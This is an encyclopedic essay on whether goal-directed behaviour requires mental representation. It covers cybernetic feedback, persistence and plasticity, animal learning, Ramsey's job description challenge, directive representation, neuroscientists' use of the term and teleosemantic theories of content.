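# Does goal-directed behaviour require mental representation?

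## What do goal-directed behaviour and mental representation mean?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that reaches an end by varying its means and that resumes after a disturbance. A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something else, such as a place, an object or an outcome that has not happened yet. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and roboticists disagree about whether goal-directed behaviour needs such states.

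A thermostat, a termite and a person building a wall illustrate the range of behaviour that might be called goal-directed. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the air cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating, then bends back as the room warms. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. A termite presses a pellet of soil onto the wall of its mound, and if the wall is broken, workers close the gap. A person building a garden wall runs out of bricks, fetches some of a different size, and still builds the wall to roughly the planned height.

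The person, the thermostat and the termite all produce a steady result in changing circumstances. The person can also describe the wall before it exists, discover that the plan was wrong, or abandon it and plant a hedge instead. The thermostat has a number on its dial, which looks a little like a stated goal. The termite has no visible equivalent, and watching it work will not settle whether it has an internal plan.

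### Purpose as feedback

The modern debate owes much to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short wartime essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted a notion of purpose that would fit both machines and animals, and they proposed to find it by examining only an object's inputs and outputs, leaving its internal structure aside.

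Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" was vague. Negative feedback made the idea more exact. If the target value is *g* and the present value is *x*, the error is *e* = *g* − *x*. In a system with negative feedback, the error controls the output, and the output changes *x* so that the error shrinks. With a thermostat's dial at 20 degrees and the room at 17, the error is 3 and the heating runs. No part of a simple thermostat performs the subtraction, though. The dial shifts the point at which a metal strip, which bends with temperature, closes the switch, and the strip's position relative to that point determines whether the heating runs.

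On this account, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful but a clock is not, because the clock's movement, however orderly, has no final condition to arrive at. A frog striking at a fly is an awkward case because the strike is over too quickly for signals from the eye to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues classified it as purposeful behaviour without feedback. They also said that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, so the frog presumably gets its signal before it strikes.

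The account also applied to disorders of movement. A machine that corrects its course too strongly will overshoot, correct again, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Similarly, when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, lift a glass of water, the hand swings further as it nears the mouth and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback. They also distinguished behaviour that involves prediction. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be. The cat's behaviour does not settle whether pursuing a goal requires mental representation. A defender of inner representations could argue that it does, because the mouse's future position sends out no signals, but predictive machines already existed in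 1943.

### Persistence, plasticity and their troubles

Later philosophers, especially Ernest Nagel, described goal-directedness in terms of persistence and plasticity. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain both with a homing torpedo. The torpedo is persistent because it turns back towards the ship after the noise of passing whales has drawn it off course. It is also plastic, since it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west. A bacterium swimming towards sugar shows both, and so does a student who stops to greet a friend on the way to a lecture.

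Lee and McShea devised ways to measure these marks of goal-directedness. They measured persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after something knocks it off its path. They measured plasticity by how much the entity's path lengthens as it starts from further away, compared with how much a straight path to the goal would lengthen. They applied both measures to bacteria moving up a chemical gradient and to a human following a heat gradient, and found that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. They set no threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

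As definitions, the two marks have well-known problems. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever it starts, yet few people would say it has a goal. Nagel replied that a goal-directed system has several distinct parts that compensate for changes in one another, which the marble lacks. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different problem for feedback in 1959. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, but an object that does not exist cannot send back correcting signals. Defining goal-directedness by what a system *would* do in other circumstances does not help much either. Tugby argues in *The property of goal‐directedness* that such a definition is hard to state without counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

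Behaviour also leaves open which goal a system has. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day. Experiments with artificial light suggest that they keep the light around them constant, but the benefit that natural selection favoured is probably something that goes along with light, such as safety from predators. The goal could therefore be the light level or the safety. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses this case to distinguish a behaviour's goal from its function, and he thinks that what a system does never fully determines what its goal is. He concludes that if goal-directed processes have anything objective in common, it must lie in the mechanism, and that the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. He is not sure that such a state exists in every case biologists have in mind, since a tadpole's growth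 into a frog, for example, would need genes that represent the frog.

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, oppose building a mechanism into the definition of goal-directed behaviour. They want to describe the behaviour before explaining it, and they complain that writers use "goal-directed" and "having a goal" interchangeably. Their example is nest building. A bird might follow a fixed series of steps, respond to local cues from the half-built nest, or draw on memory and learning. Ornithologists should find out which by experiment, and a definition that required one of these mechanisms would prejudge the result.

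Hill and colleagues' policy is better for asking whether goal-directed behaviour needs representation, because it leaves something to discover. It requires two terms. *Goal-directed behaviour* reaches an end by varying means and resumes after disturbance, whatever is going on inside. A *goal-representing system* is one whose behaviour comes from an inner state that stands for the goal. People who study AI agents make much the same distinction. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* separates goal-directedness as a way of predicting behaviour from the question of how an agent represents and uses a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with both sides of the distinction and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

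### Where biologists speak of goals

A good deal of cross-purposes comes from the fact that biologists attribute goals in three different settings, which Okasha distinguishes.

One is the mid-century debate just described, about what embryos, body temperature, migrating salmon and torpedoes might have in common. Okasha doubts that they form a natural kind, meaning a class whose members share an underlying nature. We learn nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream by studying how a salamander regrows a limb. The examples may be grouped together because people see purpose very readily.

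In the study of animal minds, the dispute is over whether an animal acts from something like a belief and a desire. An insect flying towards a light, which counts as goal-directed in the mid-century debate, is the standard example here of behaviour that is not goal-directed. Okasha thinks it likely that some animals act from inner representations, because human and animal brains are so similar, and equally likely that observers over-interpret the behaviour of other animals.

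Finally, evolutionary biologists say that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because she "wants" the queen's offspring to be reared instead. They are describing why natural selection favoured the behaviour. Okasha holds that the bee wants nothing and is responding to her hormones, but he defends this way of speaking because an organism's traits mostly serve a single end, its reproductive success. This language doesn't work when traits don't serve that end. For example, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This benefits the fluke and can't be explained by any goal of the ant's.

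### When the answer is yes by definition

In the psychology of animal learning, the narrow use is now standard. Anthony Dickinson's 2016 definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, requires an interaction between a representation of the causal link between action and outcome and a representation of the outcome's current value. Dickinson and Pérez (2018), in *Actions and Habits*, call these requirements the belief and desire criteria. Experimenters test for the desire by devaluing a reward and seeing whether the animal still works for it, and behaviour that does not meet both criteria counts as habit. The neuroscience review *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* likewise reserves the term "goal-directed" for behaviour that an agent selects and regulates using goal representations.

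On this usage, goal-directed behaviour requires mental representation by definition. The definition excludes the bacterium and the torpedo but adds nothing to what we know about how either works.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995) give a reason for this strictness in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. They argue that well-adapted behaviour is no evidence of belief and desire, since evolution may fully explain why it suits the animal's environment. Their example is a pigeon that has learned that a small visual stimulus signals food, and so pecks at it. The experimenters then change the arrangement so that a peck cancels the food. The pecking dies away because the stimulus no longer comes before food. Once the bird stops, food follows the stimulus again and the pecking returns, and this cycle can go on indefinitely. In the wild, where pecks do not make food vanish, pecking at signs of food is sensible,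 and the same pigeon would seem to know what it was doing. Evidence of belief and desire therefore has to come from situations where the animal's usual responses stop working.

Okasha thinks the belief criterion is too strict, since an animal could act on belief-like and desire-like states without being able to learn what causes what. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, makes the more basic objection that psychologists often reason in a circle. They commonly define goals as internal representations of desired states, observe behaviour that makes sense in the light of a goal, and then explain the behaviour by the goal. The goal may be mainly in the observer's head, as it was when people in a classic experiment watched a film of moving geometric shapes and attributed motives to them. Hommel still thinks there is something to find in humans. For instance, brain areas that respond to faces become active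 before people make a movement that will bring up a picture of a face. This shows that the brain codes an expected outcome in advance, though, as Hommel grants, the activity could be a by-product that doesn't help cause the movement.

### Representation, mind and consciousness

A *representation* is an inner state that stands for something, such as a goal, can be wrong or unfulfilled, and plays its role in the system because of what it stands for. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the physical state that does the representing, from the *content*, what it represents. Suppose a rat remembers that there is food in the left arm of a maze. The vehicle is some arrangement in the rat's brain, and the content is that food is on the left. If someone moves the food, the content becomes false even though the vehicle hasn't changed.

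Mental representation is a demanding notion because representations can be wrong. If someone holds a match under a thermostat's metal strip, the heating goes off in a cold room. We could say that the strip misrepresented the room's temperature or that it responded correctly to its own, and the physics would be the same. Not every biological mistake is a false representation either. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, react to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that an injury exposes. Hill and colleagues point out that this is different from detecting the injury as such. Clots can therefore form when they should not, and we can call this a mistake without supposing that platelets represent the wound.

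Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes *descriptive* content, which concerns what the world is like, from *directive* states, such as motor commands, which shape what a system does. The rat's memory of the food is descriptive, so if it does not match the world, the memory is wrong. A goal is directive, so if nobody reaches it, it is unfulfilled rather than false. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, draw the contrast by saying that an animal brings its representations into line with the world when it learns, and brings the world into line with its desires when it acts. Representation would also explain how someone can seek the Holy Grail, since the seeker needs a state with the Grail as its content, but the Grail itself need not exist.

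Having a representation requires less than having a belief or a desire. Much of cognitive science concerns *sub-personal* representations, which belong to parts of a system. For example, the visual cortex processes information about edges and movement, while the person sees the car and steps back. Beliefs and desires belong to the whole person or animal, and together they make an action reasonable. A state in early vision might represent an edge without being anybody's belief. Scientists ordinarily use "mental representation" for both kinds of state, so evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of the other.

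Representations, beliefs and goals need not be conscious. Hommel notes that researchers have tied only a few minor aspects of human action control to conscious experience, and that even for those, the evidence that consciousness plays a causal role is ambiguous. Finding a represented goal in a rat or a robot would not show whether the rat or robot is conscious.

There are broadly three views on whether goal-directed behaviour needs representations. Realists, including Shea in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, hold that some systems really contain states with content, and that these states explain what the systems achieve. Anti-representationalists hold that interactions between body, mechanism and surroundings better explain some or all goal-directed behaviour, perhaps including much that looks clever. On observer-relative views, content belongs to the description of a system. Egan holds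 in *Content is pragmatic* that content is a heuristic that explanation does not strictly need. For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, having beliefs and goals means being a system whose behaviour one can usefully predict by assuming it has them.

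## What must an inner state do to count as a representation?

Calling an inner state a representation should mean more than that it helps cause behaviour. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey developed this idea into the "job description challenge": anyone who says that a state is a representation has to explain what it does in the system that makes it one, and why its content matters to that role. Explaining why the state has one content rather than another is a separate task.

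Ramsey compares the word "representation" with "pump". Biologists can call the heart a pump because it does roughly what ordinary pumps do. Likewise, a brain state should be called a representation only if it does roughly what maps, memories or road signs do. It also has to do this without an interpreter, since a builder interprets a blueprint but nobody inside the brain interprets its states. Ward explains that an account of what makes a state a representation can be so strict that it excludes states psychologists usefully treat as representations, or so loose that a door stop represents the command "stop moving here".

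### Receptors

Ramsey thinks that much of neuroscience is too loose about what counts as a representation. Researchers find a cell that fires whenever an edge or a face appears, and say that it represents the edge or the face. Ramsey calls a state that some condition reliably sets off a *receptor*. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, yet nobody thinks its job is to represent them. If a reliable reaction were enough, the theory that thinking involves representations would shrink to the "remarkably boring thesis" that it involves states which specific conditions set off. Ramsey would call these states relay switches, and the thermostat's metal strip would be one too.

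Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, replies that a detector can become a mental representation, but it has to belong to a system that produces intelligent behaviour, help guide behaviour towards what it detects, and have a role that depends on a distinctively cognitive process, such as learning from error. The strip in a simple thermostat doesn't qualify, because nothing in the thermostat learns.

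Rupert builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who asked how a state's content could affect what the state causes. When an opera singer's note breaks a glass, the meaning of the word she sings makes no difference. Dretske answered by looking at how the state came to have its effects. Suppose a farmhand has an inner state that switches on when there is a cow in the barn, and occasionally when there is a horse. Sometimes the state leads the farmhand to fetch a milking stool. This works out well with cows and badly with horses, so learning strengthens the link between the state and fetching the stool because of the cows. The state's physical properties still cause the action each time, but its connection with cows explains why it leads the farmhand to fetch a milking stool rather than a saddle. The state now represents cows, so it is mistaken when a horse switches it on.

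This is a substantive answer to Ramsey, at least for detectors whose effects depend on learning. Other defenders of receptors require less. In *What Are Neural Representations?*, Hacohen (2022) holds that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, where a part's function is its contribution to what the larger system can do. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue that nobody yet knows which properties of the brain will explain cognition, so it is too early to rule many of them out. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) gives a practical reason for keeping the word "representation". Light, the retina and several layers of neurons come between a face and a cell's response, and saying that the cell represents the face justifies researchers in skipping these steps. This explains why the word is convenient, but it doesn't show that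 the cell does anything a relay switch couldn't.

Some philosophers accept Ramsey's complaint and ask for more than reliability. Tyler Burge, as Ward describes his view, holds that perception begins where a system can represent something as the same even though the stimulation of its sense organs varies a lot. As a person walks towards you, their image on your retina grows, but you see their height as constant. Nico Orlandi requires that a state be able to occur when the thing it represents is absent. Both want the state to be *decouplable*, meaning here that it does not depend on one particular stimulus.

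### Map-like representations

Ramsey is much more willing to count inner maps and models as representations. A *structural representation* is an inner structure that guides behaviour by resembling the thing it stands for, much as a map guides a walker. The usual example is the rat's "cognitive map" in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain. Cells there fire when the rat is in particular places, and the strength of the connections between cells corresponds to the distances between places.

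Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, follow a standard list of four conditions. The inner structure must correspond to the thing represented, and the system must exploit that correspondence in acting. The structure must also be usable "offline", as when a rat plans a route before setting out. The system must be able to detect that the structure is wrong, which in practice means correcting it after a failure. Lee and Calder present these conditions as sufficient for representation but leave open whether a state could represent without meeting them.

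Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, defines the correspondence exactly. It requires a one-to-one matching between parts of the map (*v*<sub>a</sub>, *v*<sub>b</sub> and so on) and parts of the territory (*t*<sub>a</sub>, *t*<sub>b</sub> and so on). It also requires one relation *R* on the map and one relation *R*\* in the territory such that whenever *v*<sub>a</sub> stands in *R* to *v*<sub>b</sub>, *t*<sub>a</sub> stands in *R*\* to *t*<sub>b</sub>. On a road map, *R* could be "is printed above" and *R*\* "is north of". If the dot for Paris is printed above the dot for Rome, then Paris is north of Rome.

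Structural representation meets the job description challenge because the arrangement that carries the content also affects behaviour. Moving the dot for Rome on a map changes both what the map shows and the chances that a driver using it will reach Rome.

Lee and Calder sort the objections into five types. The most sweeping is that the idea is confused, because a neural state, like an electrical circuit, cannot literally represent anything. Two others concern whether the four conditions give a structure the function of a representation, or any content. The other two concern whether the best theories in cognitive science need structural representations, and whether those theories actually describe them.

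Facchin makes an empirical objection. If structural representations are physical parts of the brain, neuroscientists should be able to observe them. Facchin examines the responses of single neurons, the maps that sheets of neurons form, and the patterns of activity across populations of neurons, and argues that none meets the conditions. His argument depends on two ways a resemblance can fail. One part of the representation may stand for several parts of what it represents, like a single dot on a map for both Paris and Rome, or the representation may show a relation that does not hold, like a map that puts Rome north of Paris.

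Facchin considers his definition liberal, but it may still be too strict for brain states to meet. Lee and Calder require only as much correspondence as the task needs, just as a tourist map with a few mistakes is still a map. *The physics of representation* reaches a more favourable verdict than Facchin's, arguing that states in both natural and artificial neural networks meet Ramsey's challenge.

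Even a perfect map can show a rat where the food is without making the rat go there, so it leaves out something that matters for goals.

### Representing a goal

Ward argues that the standard answers to Ramsey's challenge were made for descriptive states, such as memories. A goal is directive and usually concerns something that isn't yet the case, so accounts based on tracking or resemblance don't suit it. Directive representations are common in everyday life. For example, a blueprint shows a builder where to put a wall, and the painted footprints in an airport scanner show passengers where to stand.

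Just as some descriptive states are mere receptors, some directive states are what Ward calls *triggers*. A trigger reliably causes one specific behaviour without representing a command. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to say that they order the blood to distribute it. Similarly, a motoneuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires, but it does not represent the instruction "contract".

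Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. Her main example is a state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in preparing movements, that leads a monkey to grasp an object. The outcome is that the monkey has hold of the object. The behaviours are the arm and finger movements that might achieve this, depending on where the hand starts and whether the object is slippery or oddly shaped. If the same premotor state can lead to whichever movement is needed, it represents grasping.

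The inner state's contribution to behaviour has to be specific, which means roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. This excludes background conditions. For example, parts of the cerebellum keep a person upright during a throw, but they do the same for many other actions, so they don't represent throwing the ball.

It is also enough that the state *could* work through different behaviours. A premotor state that has always produced the same finger movements still counts if it would produce different ones after the loss of a finger, or with an obstacle in the way. An experimenter who only watches ordinary behaviour may therefore miss a directive representation, and has to interfere with that behaviour to find it.

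Ward draws the line here on the grounds that content should help to explain something. If a state always produces the same movement, describing how it causes that movement explains its effect, and mentioning a goal adds nothing. If it produces many different movements that have only their result in common, naming the result explains why they occur and lets us predict what the system would do in a new situation. The same applies to a person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner. The person might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, and only the intention makes these actions parts of one project.

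An earlier theory by Carolyn Price also tied directive content to flexibility. On one reading, this flexibility consists in one movement serving different functions on different occasions, as raising an arm can be a greeting or a way to shade the eyes. Ward objects that representations would then control the whipping of a bacterium's tail, however simple the bacterium's insides, because the tail takes it towards food at one time and away from danger at another. Ward instead requires that a single inner state be able to produce different behaviours.

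Price and Ward both accept the honeybee's dance as a directive representation. Ward does so because a dance brings other bees to one location, even though the flying this takes varies with the wind. The two disagree about an animal that always navigates back to its birthplace to mate. Price thinks a system with only one function does not need to represent its goal. Ward replies that if the same state makes the animal swim in water and fly in air, that state may well represent the destination.

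The most serious objection Ward considers is about how to count behaviours. A motoneuron meets its muscle at many junctions, and one could call transmitter release at each junction a different way of causing a contraction. A heart that beats 80 times a minute could be doing something different from one that beats 90 times. If we can divide behaviours this finely, every trigger passes the test. Ward has two possible replies. One is to let the purpose of the explanation decide which differences matter, but then a state is a representation only relative to somebody's purposes. The other is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward admits that this might be circular or might just move the problem. She also points out that Burge's account has the same problem, because we can divide stimuli as finely as behaviours.

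Whether a thermostat's setting passes this test depends on what we count as different behaviours. Turning the dial from 20 to 21 degrees makes the room settle about a degree warmer, so the setting makes a specific contribution to the outcome. But it works in only one way, by shifting the point at which the metal strip turns on the heating. It therefore fails the test, for much the same reason that Ward gives for rejecting the Watt governor, a mechanical regulator for steam engines. However, the setting passes if we count an hour's heating and ten minutes' heating as different behaviours.

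If the dial also controls an air conditioner, the same setting can keep the room at 20 degrees by heating it in January and cooling it in July, which ordinarily count as different behaviours. The dial then seems to pass Ward's test, yet few people would say that adding a second appliance gave the thermostat a mental representation of its goal. A defender of the test could accept that the dial represents a temperature in some minimal sense but say that *mental* representation requires more. The defender could instead say that two switches explain everything the thermostat does, but this reply is risky because a detailed enough account of the neurons might also explain everything the monkey's hand does.

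Philosophers who study signalling games seem to hold the opposite view to Ward's. In these games, a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who then acts. Many of them say that a signal is more like a command the more tightly it is tied to one action, and more like a report if the receiver acts differently in different situations. Ward replies that these philosophers have already assumed that the signal represents something and are asking what kind of content it has. If a tight connection to one action were enough to give a signal content, the heartbeat would be a command to the blood.

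A final objection is that Ward's standard would overturn much of what scientists say, because they often describe motor commands and goals as represented by states that can't produce flexible behaviour. Ward accepts this and thinks scientists should attribute content to directive states much more sparingly. Part of her defence is that scientists are themselves unsure when to speak of representation.

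### How neuroscientists use the word

The evidence for that uncertainty comes mainly from Favela and Machery's *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), which reports a survey completed by 736 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. They read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, such as pictures of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale. Three were that it represented the picture, was about it, or identified it. The others were that it responded to the picture, processed it, or carried information about it.

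Favela and Machery varied the descriptions to see which details mattered:

| What varied | Effect on calling the response a representation |
|---|---|
| A single neuron or a whole brain area responded | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses too | Psychologists were readier to use the word when it responded only to faces; there was no clear effect among neuroscientists |
| The area merely correlated with faces, or also belonged to a larger network that used its response | None found |

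Nearly all participants said that cognition involves representations. But when asked whether a particular brain response represented a picture, neuroscientists and psychologists on average answered "neither agree nor disagree". They were more comfortable saying that the brain responded to the picture or processed it. In a fourth scenario, a face area responded once to a house, and they were unwilling to call this a misrepresentation.

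In a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Machery explained why he and Favela call the concept of representation both unclear and confused. He said it is unclear because researchers don't commit themselves to anything in particular when they use it, and confused because they conflate representations with natural signs. Smoke is a natural sign of fire and cannot misrepresent it, whereas a map can misrepresent a city.

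The survey is weaker evidence of confusion than it might seem. The scenarios gave participants little information, so a researcher with a clear concept of representation might sensibly give a neutral answer. Participants may also have been unwilling to speak of misrepresentation because they doubted that the area represented anything. The neuroscientist John Krakauer, who took part in the same discussion, thinks that the word "representation" simply has two uses. Neuroscientists use it for neural activity that carries information about a stimulus. Krakauer says that this has nothing to do with *mental* representations, and he thinks a week on a neurology ward would prove to anyone that those exist.

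*A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) tries to clarify how neuroscientists use the term by proposing four criteria. Neural activity that represents something should correlate with it, the activity should affect behaviour, the behaviour should fail without the activity, and the activity should have a purpose that determines when it misrepresents. The fourth criterion matters because correlation alone doesn't determine what the activity represents. Many animals flee from a dark shape that grows quickly in their field of view. Their brain activity correlates with a pattern of light, but the light itself is harmless, so it is natural to say that the activity represents something dangerous. The third criterion seems too strict, because if a brain had two independent routes to the same behaviour, losing the activity in either one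 would not prevent the behaviour.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, which *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* published in 2026, define three of their four dimensions mathematically. Suppose that we want to know whether a neural response *r* represents the ripeness *s* of an apple, and not some other feature *n*, such as the colour of its packaging. Let *H* be the uncertainty about a variable and *I* the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given that we already know". Then:

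- sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes;
- specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*), the share of the variation in the response that ripeness explains;
- invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*), which is 1 if packaging makes no further difference to the response once we know the ripeness.

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance can differ for the same neurons. Suppose half the apples are ripe, and half of the ripe apples and half of the unripe ones come in red packaging and the rest in green. The neurons have four patterns of activity, one for each combination. You can always tell from the pattern whether the apple is ripe, so sensitivity is 1. The response has two bits of variation, but only one concerns ripeness, so specificity is 1/2. Packaging explains all the remaining variation, so invariance is 0.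 If the second bit were random noise, invariance would be 1 and the other two values would stay the same.

The fourth dimension, functionality, is whether the brain uses the information, and no correlation can establish that. The best evidence comes from changing the neural response directly. In a 1990 experiment, researchers electrically stimulated neurons in monkeys' brains that respond most to movement in a particular direction, and the monkeys' reports of what they had seen shifted towards that direction. Pohl and colleagues set goals aside, because a representation of a goal can occur whatever state the world is in.

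Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises a 2026 reply by Krakauer and Ramsey, who argue that Pohl and colleagues exaggerate what neuroscientists gain by talking of representations. They say that treating the same states as "causal mediators", links in a chain between stimulus and response, explains and predicts just as much. For example, if the neurons stimulated in the monkey experiment are a relay between the eye and the report, stimulating them should shift the report whether or not they represent movement. Krakauer and Ramsey want stronger evidence that a state is a representation, such as evidence about how higher-level computations use it.

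Realists have answers to this. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends against Egan the view that content plays a part in neuroscientific explanations. Kenneth Aizawa, whose paper Sprevak and Fallon also summarise, thinks the search for correlations overlooks another kind of evidence. Scientists often infer an unobserved state because it would best explain what they observe, and they can infer representations in the same way. This approach suits goals better than correlation does. When a monkey reaches for a nut, it doesn't have the nut yet, so a neuroscientist has no present outcome to correlate with its brain activity. But an experimenter can block the monkey's arm and see whether the same inner state now produces a different reach.

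## What makes an inner state about one thing rather than another?

If an experimenter blocks a monkey's arm as it reaches for a nut, and the same premotor state then produces a different reach, the state probably represents a goal. But a successful reach brings the monkey both a nut and relief from hunger, and the experiment does not show which of these the state is about. The most developed answers come from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which a state's content depends on biological or similar functions.

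### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it, but this makes misrepresentation impossible. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004) gives the example of Joan, who has an inner state that cats usually cause. One day a small fox causes it instead, and we want to say that Joan has mistaken the fox for a cat. But if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents *a cat or a small fox*, and Joan is right. Any other apparent mistake would become part of the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

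Counting only reliable causes doesn't help. In Dretske's early work, a state indicates a condition only if the probability of the condition is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. A state that indicates a cat therefore never occurs without a cat, so error is again impossible.

A state also need not be about its most frequent cause. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and monkeys that hear it look up. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls. The calls could benefit the monkeys anyway, since looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal. The call would still mean that there is an eagle, even though it was usually wrong.

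Teleosemantics allows for error by appealing to functions. A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping blood, which is why we say something is wrong with it. Most versions use *selected-effect functions*. As Artiga explains in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, a trait's function is the effect that explains why recent selection favoured traits of its type. Salivary glands have the function of secreting saliva because selection favoured them for that effect.

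A trait can have a function that it rarely fulfils. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though nearly all of them die without doing so. Learning, like evolution, can do the selecting, because it also preserves some states and discards others according to their effects. Perhaps the training of an artificial network does too.

### Causes or uses

Teleosemanticists disagree about which functions determine content. Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating the fuel level, so a needle stuck at "full" misrepresents an empty tank.

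Karen Neander developed this approach for perception. On her account, a visual system has the function of responding to red things by going into a certain state, and that state represents red. But light and the retina come between a red apple and the brain, and selection favoured responding to those as well. Neander holds that when selection favoured responding to two things, the state represents the first rather than the second if responding to the second was a means of responding to the first, and not the other way round. Animals benefited from responding to the light an apple reflects because it let them respond to the apple's colour, so by this test the state represents the colour rather than the light.

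Ruth Millikan gives more weight to how organisms use a state. On her account, every representation passes from a *producer* to a *consumer*, and selection or learning has adapted the two to each other. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. Diving helped to preserve this habit on the past occasions when it saved beavers, and it saved them because there was danger at the time and place of the slap. For Millikan, the slap therefore represents danger at that time and place. Occasions when beavers dived without any danger don't count, however many there were, because they did nothing to preserve the habit.

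Slaps at different times and places represent danger at different times and places. Millikan calls this kind of systematic correspondence a mapping rule. The honeybee's dance has a more complex mapping rule, in which the direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. A bee can therefore represent a location that no bee has danced about before. The producer and consumer can also be parts of a single animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

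Papineau has a similar theory. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, and its biological purpose is to achieve some end *E*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures *B* achieves *E*.

Papineau applies the theory to goals as well. A desire represents the result that it has the function of producing, so the desire for water is about getting water into the body. Water also keeps the animal alive, but the desire's *specific function* is only the most immediate effect that it has the function of producing. If the animal drinks and its stomach then malfunctions, the desire has still performed that function.

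This account works less well for desires that selection cannot have favoured, such as John's desire to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Papineau could reply that John's desire, though new, combines simpler concepts that do have functions. But he would need to explain in detail how these concepts get their content.

Shea sets three requirements for a system to represent something. First, it must produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, while one that also closes them when the light changes just passes. Second, selection, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised the outcome. Third, the system's inner parts must correlate with things in the world, or correspond to them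 as a map does, in a way that helps to produce the outcome. Robustness in this sense is close to what makes behaviour goal-directed, so Shea's account closely links having representational content to achieving goals.

### The frog and the speck

Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past them. These are often flies, but a frog will also snap at a flying speck of mud. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the inner state that causes the snap represents.

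| Account | What the frog's state represents | Is the frog in error when it snaps at mud? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske (in 1986) | Nothing determinate, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect the same thing | No clear answer |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau | A flying insect | Yes |
| Shea | Probably an insect or food, since these explain success | Probably |

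The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that functions cannot determine content. Suppose that all the small, dark, moving specks in a frog's pond are flies. Then we can say equally well that frogs evolved to detect flies or that they evolved to detect specks. A problem remains even if some of the specks are mud, because responding to specks helped frogs to catch insects, which fed them, which helped them to reproduce, and selection favoured the response because of this whole chain.

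Neander's answer depends on what a frog's visual system can respond to. It doesn't respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. On this account, a frog that snaps at mud has seen correctly but been unlucky. Frogs can still make errors, as when those with damage to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. Neander also argues that her answer fits the science of vision, according to which animals represent the surface features of objects before deeper properties such as edibility.

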